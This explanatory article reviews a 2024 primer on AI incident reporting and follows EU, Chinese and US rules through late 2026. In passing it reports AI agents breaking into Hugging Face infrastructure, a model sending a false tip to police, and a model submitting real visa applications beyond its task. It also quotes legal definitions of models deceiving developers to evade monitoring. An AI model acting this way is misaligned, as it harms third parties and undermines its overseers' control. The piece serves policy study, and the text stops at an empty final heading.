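# Elliot McKernon and Deric Cheng's review of AI incident reporting rules

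## The review and what it means by incident reporting

AI incident reporting means recording events in which an AI system harmed someone or could have, and passing the record to people who can act on it, such as a regulator, the system's maker or the public. Aviation and workplace safety have relied on such reports for decades. The practice was still new for AI in early 2024, when Deric Cheng and Elliot McKernon of the research group Convergence Analysis wrote a short review of it. They described what the European Union, China and the United States required or proposed, looked at two older American reporting systems, and named what they thought was missing.

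The review exists in two versions. The first, *AI Incident Reporting* ("the post"), appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on 11 March 2024, according to the GreaterWrong archive. The second is a chapter in a longer policy report, *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape* (Cheng and McKernon, 2024), which revised the text in May 2024 and gave a new definition of incident reporting. The archive lists the post under Cheng's name alone, but both names are on the report and on a later post in the same series, *AI Model Registries* (Cheng and McKernon, 2024), so there is no good way to credit any one claim to either of them.

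Cheng led governance research at Convergence and had previously been an engineer at Google and then at the blockchain company Alchemy. McKernon, a writer-researcher at Convergence with a doctorate in mathematics, had worked as a science and technology writer since 2020. Convergence is a non-profit that studies how to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a disaster on that scale. It began as a research collaboration in 2017. Kristoffersson and Cheng (2024) relaunched it with a team of ten in *Announcing Convergence Analysis* on 7 March 2024, four days before the post.

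The post was the first in a planned series of about ten, each on one area of AI regulation. Convergence Analysis meant the series as a primer for policymakers, researchers and anyone else who wanted an overview. According to the dates in GreaterWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)*, posts on safety evaluations, model registries and disclosure rules followed before the end of March, and the full nine-chapter report came out on 28 May. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* ranks the report as the group's most-read publication of the year and notes that BlueDot Impact included it in its AI governance curriculum.

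The review is a primer and is mostly descriptive. It surveys existing rules, forecasts that all three governments will require reports of severe incidents within two to three years, and lists three gaps. It makes no formal recommendations, although the list of gaps leans towards advice, since Cheng and McKernon call the lack of near-miss reporting "critical" and sketch a neutral organisation that could collect confidential reports. They do not say who would pay for such a body, what a report should contain or how soon it would be due. Convergence had planned separate reports for questions like these, and Kristoffersson and Cheng named incident databases as a possible subject. The group's account of its 2024 work lists full proposals on model registries and on registering AI chips, but nothing comparable on incidents.

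### What the reports are for

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend doses of a blood thinner by body weight. Someone enters a patient's weight in pounds, the system treats the figure as kilograms, and the recommended dose is more than twice the right one. A pharmacist notices and corrects it. A week later the same thing happens on another ward, but nobody notices. A nurse gives the dose, and the patient bleeds badly.

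Cheng and McKernon describe the purpose of reporting as a feedback loop, and the hospital example shows how it is supposed to work. First, someone records both events. A single record looks like a typing mistake, but comparing it with a dozen others, some from different hospitals, reveals a pattern of doses 2.2 times the right amount. Someone then looks for the cause and finds that the software accepts a weight without requiring a unit. The developer adds a check, and the correction reaches every hospital that uses the system, including those where nothing has gone wrong yet.

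The people who see the problem and the people who can fix it work in different organisations. The pharmacist who knows about the wrong dose cannot change the software, and the developer was not on the ward to see what happened. Unless a report reaches the developer, the loop stops at its first step.

Even then, a report may not reveal much. In the post, Convergence Analysis said systematic documentation lets people "understand the root causes of failures". In the chapter, Cheng and McKernon wrote more modestly that it lets them "initiate inquiries into causes of failure". The later wording is better, because a note that a patient received too much of a drug does not contain the reason. An investigator with access to the system has to find it.

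### From the post's definition to the chapter's

The definition changed more than the rationale did. In the post, incident reporting means that AI labs record, voluntarily or because the law requires it, "any unexpected events, malfunctions, or adverse effects" after their systems are deployed. In the chapter, it means that developers and deployers "publicly report" near misses and the adverse effects of AI systems in use. Cheng and McKernon left the older wording in the May report's table of contents, so the report contains both definitions.

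The first change is that the chapter asks for reports from deployers as well as labs. Labs are companies that build AI models, while deployers put a system to use, often one that somebody else built, as the hospital does. Under the post's wording, only the maker of the dosing system has anything to document, and it may never hear of either patient. The chapter adds the hospital, where the pharmacist and the nurse are. This is a clear improvement, but it raises a practical question that Cheng and McKernon leave open. When developer and deployer both have a duty to report, each may assume the other has done so, or both may report and the same event is counted twice.

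The chapter also covers fewer kinds of event than the post. The post includes surprises and malfunctions whether or not they threatened anyone, so a dosing system that froze harmlessly for ten minutes would qualify. The chapter includes only events that caused harm and near misses. The pharmacist's catch, which could only count as a malfunction under the post, is a near miss under the chapter. Someone must now judge whether an odd event could have caused serious harm before it counts as a near miss, which is easier with a drug dose than with a strange answer from a general-purpose chatbot.

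A company can document an event without showing the record to anyone outside, but reporting it publicly lets anyone read it. The definition did need to move towards disclosure, because the feedback loop in both versions has regulators, developers and the public all learning from the same events. But "publicly" is too strong for the chapter's own examples. Cheng and McKernon describe European duties to report to authorities, and they credit the success of the American aviation system partly to its confidentiality. Read literally, their definition would exclude both. It makes more sense if "publicly" means "to someone outside the organisation".

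Both the original and revised wordings tie incidents to systems in deployment or use, so neither clearly covers events during training or in a developer's own tests before release.

In the chapter, but not in the post, Cheng and McKernon divide incidents into accidents, which caused significant damage, injury or harm to a person, property or equipment, and near misses, which could have done so but did not. The overdose that the nurse gave is an accident, and the one that the pharmacist stopped is a near miss. The same software fault was behind both. Near misses are worth collecting because they provide the same information about the system without anyone being harmed.

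Small harms have no clear place in this division. Suppose the nurse gives the wrong dose and the patient suffers only a bruise. Calling this a near miss seems odd, since the patient was harmed, but it isn't an accident either, since the harm wasn't significant. This gap matters more for AI than for aircraft, because some of the problems that Cheng and McKernon want reporting to catch, such as biased decisions and breaches of privacy, can harm each person only slightly even when the total harm is serious.

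Others have also struggled to define an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Its working definition, which is not presented as ideal or ready for use, also includes both events that resulted in harm and events that could have but did not. On that basic point, this later paper agrees more with the chapter than with the post.

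Cheng and McKernon thank three outside reviewers of the report, Ben Harack, Melissa Hopkins and Sean McGregor, particularly for help on incident reporting and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. McGregor launched the AI Incident Database, the public collection that Cheng and McKernon present as the leading tool of its kind. McGregor is now on the emeritus board of the organisation behind it, which has no governance role, according to the database. The new definition brings the chapter closer to the database's scope, which includes near harms, but Cheng and McKernon do not say which changes came from which reviewer.

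### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting

Both versions of the definition allow for voluntary practices and legal requirements. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from the same month as the post, makes a finer division between three routes by which a report can leave the place where the event happened. Dixon and Frase wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

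- **Mandatory reporting:** regulations oblige an organisation to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. A law might require the hospital to tell a health regulator about the patient who bled.
- **Voluntary reporting:** individuals and groups may report, and have encouragement and often guidelines for doing so, usually to an agency or a professional body. The pharmacist might send an account of the dose that never reached the patient.
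- **Citizen reporting:** members of the public, journalists or watchdog groups do the reporting. The second patient's family might go to a newspaper.

Dixon and Frase emphasize reports to an independent outside body. This is a useful middle position between the post, whose definition a lab could satisfy with an internal file, and the chapter, where everything is public.

Dixon and Frase argue that no single route is enough. According to CSET's summary of the evidence, reliance on voluntary reports in American healthcare left incidents unreported and produced data that researchers could not compare. In cybersecurity, the US government has moved from voluntary standards towards mandates in selected areas. Transport has boards that investigate root causes and turn the findings into safety measures, which the hospital's reports could not do by themselves. Dixon and Frase therefore recommend using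 all three routes together, with a common minimum of information in each report, a standard way of classifying incidents, and an independent agency to investigate the significant ones. The review does not go as far as proposing such a design.

### The AI Incident Database

Citizen reporting was the one route with some activity in early 2024, though CSET found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents this way. The AI Incident Database, which Cheng and McKernon call the most prominent public example of a reporting tool, uses this model.

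The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit project, manages the AI Incident Database, which has collected incidents since 2018, according to UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. Its stated aim in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is to index "harms or near harms" from AI systems in the real world, modelled on similar databases in aviation and computer security.

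Each entry starts as a submission from a developer, a researcher or any member of the public. Most of the material comes from news coverage and other public sources. Editors number each incident, and one incident can have several reports. Users can search the collection, download it, or sort it by type of harm, severity and the field where the incident happened. VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025) mentions entries on deepfake investment scams, data leaks and collisions involving cars on autopilot.

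In November 2025 the collection held more than 1,200 incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported another 148 from May through July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618. That is close to fifty a month, but the figure is a poor guide to how often AI systems cause harm because it depends on what journalists notice, what people submit and how much time the editors have. A CSET explainer on the Dixon and Frase paper describes incident databases as dependent on volunteers for data entry and on uneven funding from donations.

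*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, treats uncertainty as unavoidable in the editors' work and proposes ways to handle doubt about an incident's cause, the extent and severity of the harm, and the technical details of the system. McGregor and Heather Frase are among its co-authors. Frase also co-wrote the CSET paper and was affiliated with the Responsible AI Collaborative. The people who study AI incident reporting overlap to a fair extent with those who do it, so their agreement about what the field needs is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

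Cheng and McKernon name two limits of the database, in nearly the same words in the post and in the chapter that McGregor reviewed. The database follows no regulatory standard, and it doesn't require the developer of the system involved to provide input or a resolution. In the hospital case, a newspaper story about the second patient could become an entry within weeks. The entry would record that an AI system had recommended a dangerous dose, but it might never record why, because the developer would have no duty to explain the fault or confirm a fix. The first patient would probably not appear in the database, because a dose that a pharmacist quietly corrects does not make the news.

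## Reporting duties in the European Union and China

Unlike the AI Incident Database, a regulator with the right law can make a developer explain a fault. In March 2024 the European Union was about to adopt such a law, and China had a draft rule on cybersecurity incidents that might have covered some AI failures. Convergence Analysis discussed both in the post. It listed the European harms correctly, but it named the wrong authority and overstated the scope of the duty on general-purpose AI. It also summarised the Chinese draft but expected too much from it.

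### The European definition and two corrections

The EU AI Act's most detailed rules cover high-risk AI systems. These are systems with certain sensitive uses, such as emotion recognition, and AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Legislators added separate duties for general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots, after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

Both sets of reporting duties depend on the term "serious incident". Convergence Analysis took the definition from Article 3(44) of the draft. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

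- a person's death, or serious damage to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or the environment

The final Act, from June 2024, keeps the four harms with minor wording changes. It moves the definition to Article 3(49) and the duty to report on high-risk systems from Article 62 to Article 73, so the post's article numbers are out of date.

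The word "indirectly" matters because a person often acts between the AI system and the harm, as the nurse who gave the overdose did in the hospital example. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the European Commission's draft guidance on the definition counts indirect harm and gives a wrong medical analysis as the example. The dose that the pharmacist stopped would not qualify because it led to none of the four harms.

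McKernon and Cheng incorrectly write that developers report incidents to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, reports on high-risk systems go to the market surveillance authority, the national office that polices products on sale, in the member state where the incident occurred. A definition in Article 3(48) gives the Supervisor that role only for AI systems that EU institutions use or put into service, and this may be the source of the mistake.

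The second correction is that Article 55 of the final Act puts the reporting duty only on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Convergence Analysis described a duty on developers of "general purpose AI" systems without this limit.

### Deadlines for high-risk systems

Article 73 applies to the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. Reaching that conclusion could take months, so the Act also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

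| Incident | Outer limit |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that affects people in several countries. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects the system was a cause. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

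The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in any way that could make the causes harder to find later. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. These rules cover much of the feedback loop that Cheng and McKernon wanted, including investigation as well as reporting, but Article 73 has no step for telling other developers or the public what went wrong.

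Article 73 also has an exception that would probably cover the hospital's dosing software. If an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights law. The patient's bleeding would fall under the EU's medical device rules, which have their own reporting duties. A similar exception applies to sensitive uses where other EU law already requires equivalent reports. "Serious harm to health" therefore covers fewer medical cases than the post's summary suggests.

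### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55 as requiring providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The article sets no deadline in days. Providers must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

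The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets specific reporting deadlines. Independent experts drafted the code, and developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, summarises the deadlines in an indicator on incident reporting. A company that signs must send its first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must describe the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause.

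Signatories must also look for incidents themselves, in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. This partly addresses Cheng and McKernon's complaint that developers did not have to respond to entries in the AI Incident Database. If an entry in such a database describes a serious incident involving a signatory's systemic-risk model, the signatory must now explain the incident to the AI Office.

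The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes.

The weak point is the definition of "serious incident". In the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from October 2026, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch point out that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems and never adapted it to models. "Property" in the fourth harm appears to mean physical objects, so a model that breaks into a company's servers and copies data without damaging equipment may have caused none of the four harms. This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face,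 a platform for sharing AI models.

In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission therefore counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The Code has similar wording, but neither document binds a court. Bastians and Herbosch find the wider reading convincing because the duty exists to keep the regulator informed about systemic risk, and a narrow reading would defeat that purpose. That is a good argument, but a company that does not want to report can still cite the text of Article 3(49). It may have a second argument if the model was never for sale, because the Act essentially applies to models on the EU market, and its application to a model that a developer uses only internally is less certain.

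The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began that day. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists information requests, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

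### What the 2026 amendment changed

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July and postponed most of them. Legislators explain in its recitals that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing EU safety law.

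The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is outside that chapter and still applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. On paper, providers of high-risk systems have had to report serious incidents since then, although they don't yet have to meet the safety requirements for those systems.

It is doubtful whether the duty binds anyone yet. Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, determines which systems are high-risk, and nearly all of it has been postponed. A provider can therefore argue that no system has the legal status that would trigger a report. The amended Article 111 also applies "this Regulation" to high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The provider of a biometric identification system that went on sale in October 2026 might not owe a report even in 2028 if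 the system is never significantly redesigned. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

The reporting duty in Article 73 seems to have little practical effect before December 2027, because Article 111 refers to the whole regulation and its wording is hard to interpret any other way. On the other hand, legislators listed the sections they wanted to postpone and could easily have added Article 73, and regulators may want early reports precisely because the safety requirements are late. Even if the duty has little effect until then, a careful provider would report, since reporting is far less trouble than a dispute with the authorities.

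Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September. It accepted comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. The draft would not resolve the question, because it predates the amendment by ten months. It also does not cover general-purpose models, as the European Commission (2025) states in its introduction.

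The amendment also changed who receives some reports. The AI Office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, as well as AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers of these systems report serious incidents to the AI Office, within the same time limits as before. For example, if a company sells a recruitment tool built on its own general-purpose model and the tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, the company reports to the AI Office. An independent firm that built the same tool on the same model would report to the national authority where the incident happened. National authorities also remain responsible for AI in medical devices and other regulated products.

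This should help the AI Office notice when one model causes trouble in several countries. It helps the country where the harm occurred less, because under Article 75(1a) the AI Office passes the information to the state where the provider or its legal representative is based. A French applicant's case could go to the AI Office and then to Ireland, and that paragraph includes no step for informing the French authority.

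The AI Office can inspect these companies' premises, order access to their systems and fine them for breaking any applicable provision of the Act. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

### China's cybersecurity measures

For China, Convergence Analysis relied mainly on a draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The post dates the draft to 20 December 2023, but the regulator published it on 8 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China adopted National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures*.

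The draft sorted cybersecurity incidents into four grades: extremely severe, severe, relatively severe and general. Operators had to report the top three within one hour. As Convergence Analysis summarised the thresholds, an incident reached those grades if, among other things, it

- shut down critical information infrastructure entirely for over half an hour, or knocked out its main function for over two hours
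- affected the work and life of more than 10% of a city's population
- affected the water, power, heating, fuel or transport of more than 100,000 people
- caused direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, about $694,000 at the time

The regulator adopted the final measures on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. They keep the four grades. According to an English version from CBL Translations, the accompanying classification guidelines give examples and build on a national standard.

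Accounts of the new deadlines differ. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* gives one hour for serious incidents and 30 minutes for the most critical. A headline from the law firm DLA Piper (2025) gives four hours for certain incidents. Both can be right if the limit depends on the operator as well as the severity, with the shortest times for critical infrastructure and four hours for ordinary network operators. In that case, a typical chatbot company has more time than under the draft, but still far less than the two days the EU allows in its most urgent cases.

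The measures add detail to older laws. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) traces the main reporting duties to China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Those laws therefore set the penalties for operators that fail to report.

### Do the Chinese measures cover harm from AI?

Convergence Analysis acknowledged that the draft did not mention frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, but inferred that "any of the negative outcomes above" would have to be reported if the use of such a model caused them. This inference assumes that the thresholds define what operators must report. In the final measures, the thresholds only grade the severity of events that already meet the definition of a cybersecurity incident.

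An official of the Chinese regulator defined a cybersecurity incident in answers to journalists, which the news site Huanqiu carried as *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*. It is an event that harms networks and information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The cause can be a cyberattack, human action, a security flaw, a defect in hardware or software, or an event outside anyone's control.

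Many AI failures fit this definition, so the inference holds for them. If an AI agent breaks into a power company's control system and cuts power to 200,000 people, the company must report the attack because it harmed an information system, just as it would if a person had broken in. A bank must also report if a faulty AI coding tool deletes its customer records.

Suppose that a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to take an antacid and go to bed, and the man dies. On any ordinary reading, the chatbot's company has no duty to report the death under these measures. The company is a network operator, since the measures apply to anyone who provides services through a network in China, and one could call the bad advice the result of a software defect. But the definition treats a defect only as a cause, and the harm must fall on a network, a system, its data or its applications. Here the servers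 ran normally and nobody lost any data. Treating the chatbot as a "business application" damaged by its own bad answer would stretch the rule far beyond the intrusions, data thefts and service disruptions that CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* describes as its background. A biased hiring system, or a trading model that loses 10 million yuan through poor decisions, would fall outside the measures for the same reason.

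Convergence Analysis also suggested that the regulator had two aims, to bring scattered reporting rules together and to prepare for advanced AI. The first is close to the official's own account, which does not list AI among the reasons for the measures. The three reasons it gives are limiting the damage from incidents, filling in the details of existing law and following international practice.

The three Chinese AI regulations that Convergence Analysis listed require providers to report certain kinds of content, whether or not the content hurt anyone. They cover recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or AI-altered media such as deepfakes) and generative AI services. Article 7 of the recommendation algorithm rules requires companies to have systems for handling security incidents, but the passage quoted in the post doesn't require them to report anything. Providers must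 report unlawful content they discover under Article 9 of the same rules and Article 14 of the generative AI rules, and "illegal or negative information" under Article 10 of the deep synthesis rules. If a chatbot produces a banned text, its provider must stop it and report the text, even if only one user saw it and came to no harm. Mistaken medical advice that led to a death might not have to be reported, because it isn't obviously unlawful content.

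The same death in Europe would probably have to be reported. The chatbot's advice would have led indirectly to a person's death, which is the first harm listed in Article 3(49). If the chatbot ran on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, Article 55 would require the model's provider to report the death to the AI Office.

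## Reporting duties in the United States and the forecast for all three

Cheng and McKernon wrote that the United States had no "existing or proposed legislation regarding reporting databases for AI-related incidents". The sentence first appeared in Convergence Analysis' *AI Incident Reporting* in March 2024, and they kept it in the May chapter. The claim was defensible in March only on a narrow reading, and by the end of May it was wrong even on that reading.

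### What the review missed

The review's largest omission is a federal road safety rule. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. The order covers driverless cars and systems that steer and brake while a human supervises. Under its original terms, a company had one day to report a crash that killed someone or sent someone to hospital, if the system had been on in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA publishes the reports as a downloadable dataset.

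The agency has also enforced the order. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In June 2025 NHTSA loosened the order, extending the one-day limit to five days, but kept the basic duty to report.

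The United States therefore had mandatory reporting for one kind of AI system almost three years before the post, and a public database of the reports from June 2022. The review's sentence would mislead a reader who wanted to know whether any American AI company had to report accidents. It is literally true, because NHTSA issued the order itself under an older traffic safety statute, so the order is not legislation. But Cheng and McKernon also discuss an executive order in the same passage, and that is not legislation either.

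California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, a month before the post. As introduced, the bill would have made developers of the largest models report safety incidents to a new state office. The version the legislature passed in August would have given them 72 hours to report and sent the reports to the state's attorney general, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

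By the standard Cheng and McKernon apply to China, SB 1047 counts, even though it created a reporting duty and no database. They describe the Chinese draft as the announcement of "a governmental incident reporting database", although every requirement they list from it is a duty to report. A database keeps reports together for comparison, whether or not anyone had to send them. No one is required to report to the AI Incident Database, for example.

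On 1 May 2024, US Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have set up a public database for voluntary reports of AI security and safety incidents, including near misses. Congress never passed it, but it was proposed legislation, and the chapter came out four weeks later with the old sentence unchanged. CSET also overlooked American proposals when it reviewed government initiatives around the world. It listed China, the European Union, Brazil and Canada as having enacted or proposed mandatory AI incident reporting, but not the United States.

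### The 2023 executive order

The review's American material comes from President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Cheng and McKernon cite two provisions that they say "essentially request the creation of domain-specific incident databases". This is a generous description of the first, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up a programme with staff to collect reports of AI-related intellectual property theft and investigate cases that affected national security. If a rival company steals an AI model's code, the model has not harmed anyone, so the theft is not an AI incident under either of the review's definitions.

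The provision on clinical errors fits much better. It called for a common way to identify and record errors caused by AI in healthcare, and for specifications for a central repository of incidents that harmed patients. The overdose in the hospital example would have belonged there. The review understates this part of the order. In its shortened quotation, the Secretary of Health and Human Services is to "consider appropriate actions", but those words come from a separate paragraph about anti-discrimination law. For clinical errors, the order required the secretary to establish the programme within a year, in partnership with patient safety organisations, which collect voluntary reports from hospitals and doctors.

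Neither provision required hospitals or AI developers to report anything. President Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025.

### Three state laws

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended incident reporting among other measures. The legislature then passed SB 53, which AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes as a weaker sequel to the vetoed bill. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

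California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident". The term covers four events:

- someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation, and this leads to death or bodily injury
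- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

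These thresholds are high. The death of the man whom a chatbot told to take an antacid would probably be reported in Europe, but not in California, because nobody tampered with the model's weights or lost control of it, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. Only the item on deception clearly applies before any harm.

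Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the Office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year. Frontier developers of any size must report, but the Act lets the attorney general seek a fine for failing to do so, of up to $1 million, only from those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

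New York and Illinois adopted California's definition almost word for word and shortened the deadline. New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Illinois law, SB 315, followed on 6 July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first of the three to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028. The delay does not apply to incident reports, because the reporting section in the Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no later starting date.

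| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
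| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

"Reasonable belief" starts the reporting period earlier than "discovery", since a developer can have good grounds to suspect an incident well before confirming it. In all three states, though, the deadline depends on what the developer knows. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Such a tip almost certainly doesn't count as a critical safety incident, but even if it did, a 72-hour limit would not have shortened the two months before Anthropic noticed.

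In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi (2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two laws. The report adds that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. That is a reasonable worry with a definition this narrow.

### Federal action in 2026

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in the September Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no single federal law aimed at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and no broad duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. Some general laws do apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. The Food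 and Drug Administration also requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their medical devices, including those that use AI. Merken and Scarcella mention California's law only for its rules on publishing risk assessments, so they slightly understate what American law requires.

Federal interest grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure in July. In October Anthropic disclosed another incident. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form, and when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models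 and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for such reports.

The word "must" is misleading because a White House task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, and the process was still being designed. Developers that want government contracts or goodwill still have reason to comply.

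The next day the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST sets technical standards, the NSA handles electronic intelligence and CISA is responsible for civilian cybersecurity. The ten practices are voluntary. They start with technical controls and monitoring, and the last two are "Notify Government" and sharing information publicly. They apply to a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed.

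The visa applications seem to fit that definition, as Hoefer observes, but they would not fit California's, because nobody was hurt and, by Hoefer's account, the model did not deceive Anthropic. The broadest American definition is therefore in a document that no company has to follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, lists updated incident response guidelines and information sharing as future work.

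Merken and Scarcella also describe two proposals before Congress. One would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. The other, in the Senate, would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. Neither is law yet, and any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Existing federal duties come from the crash order and from rules not written for AI, such as those on securities, medical devices and personal data.

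### Scoring the forecast

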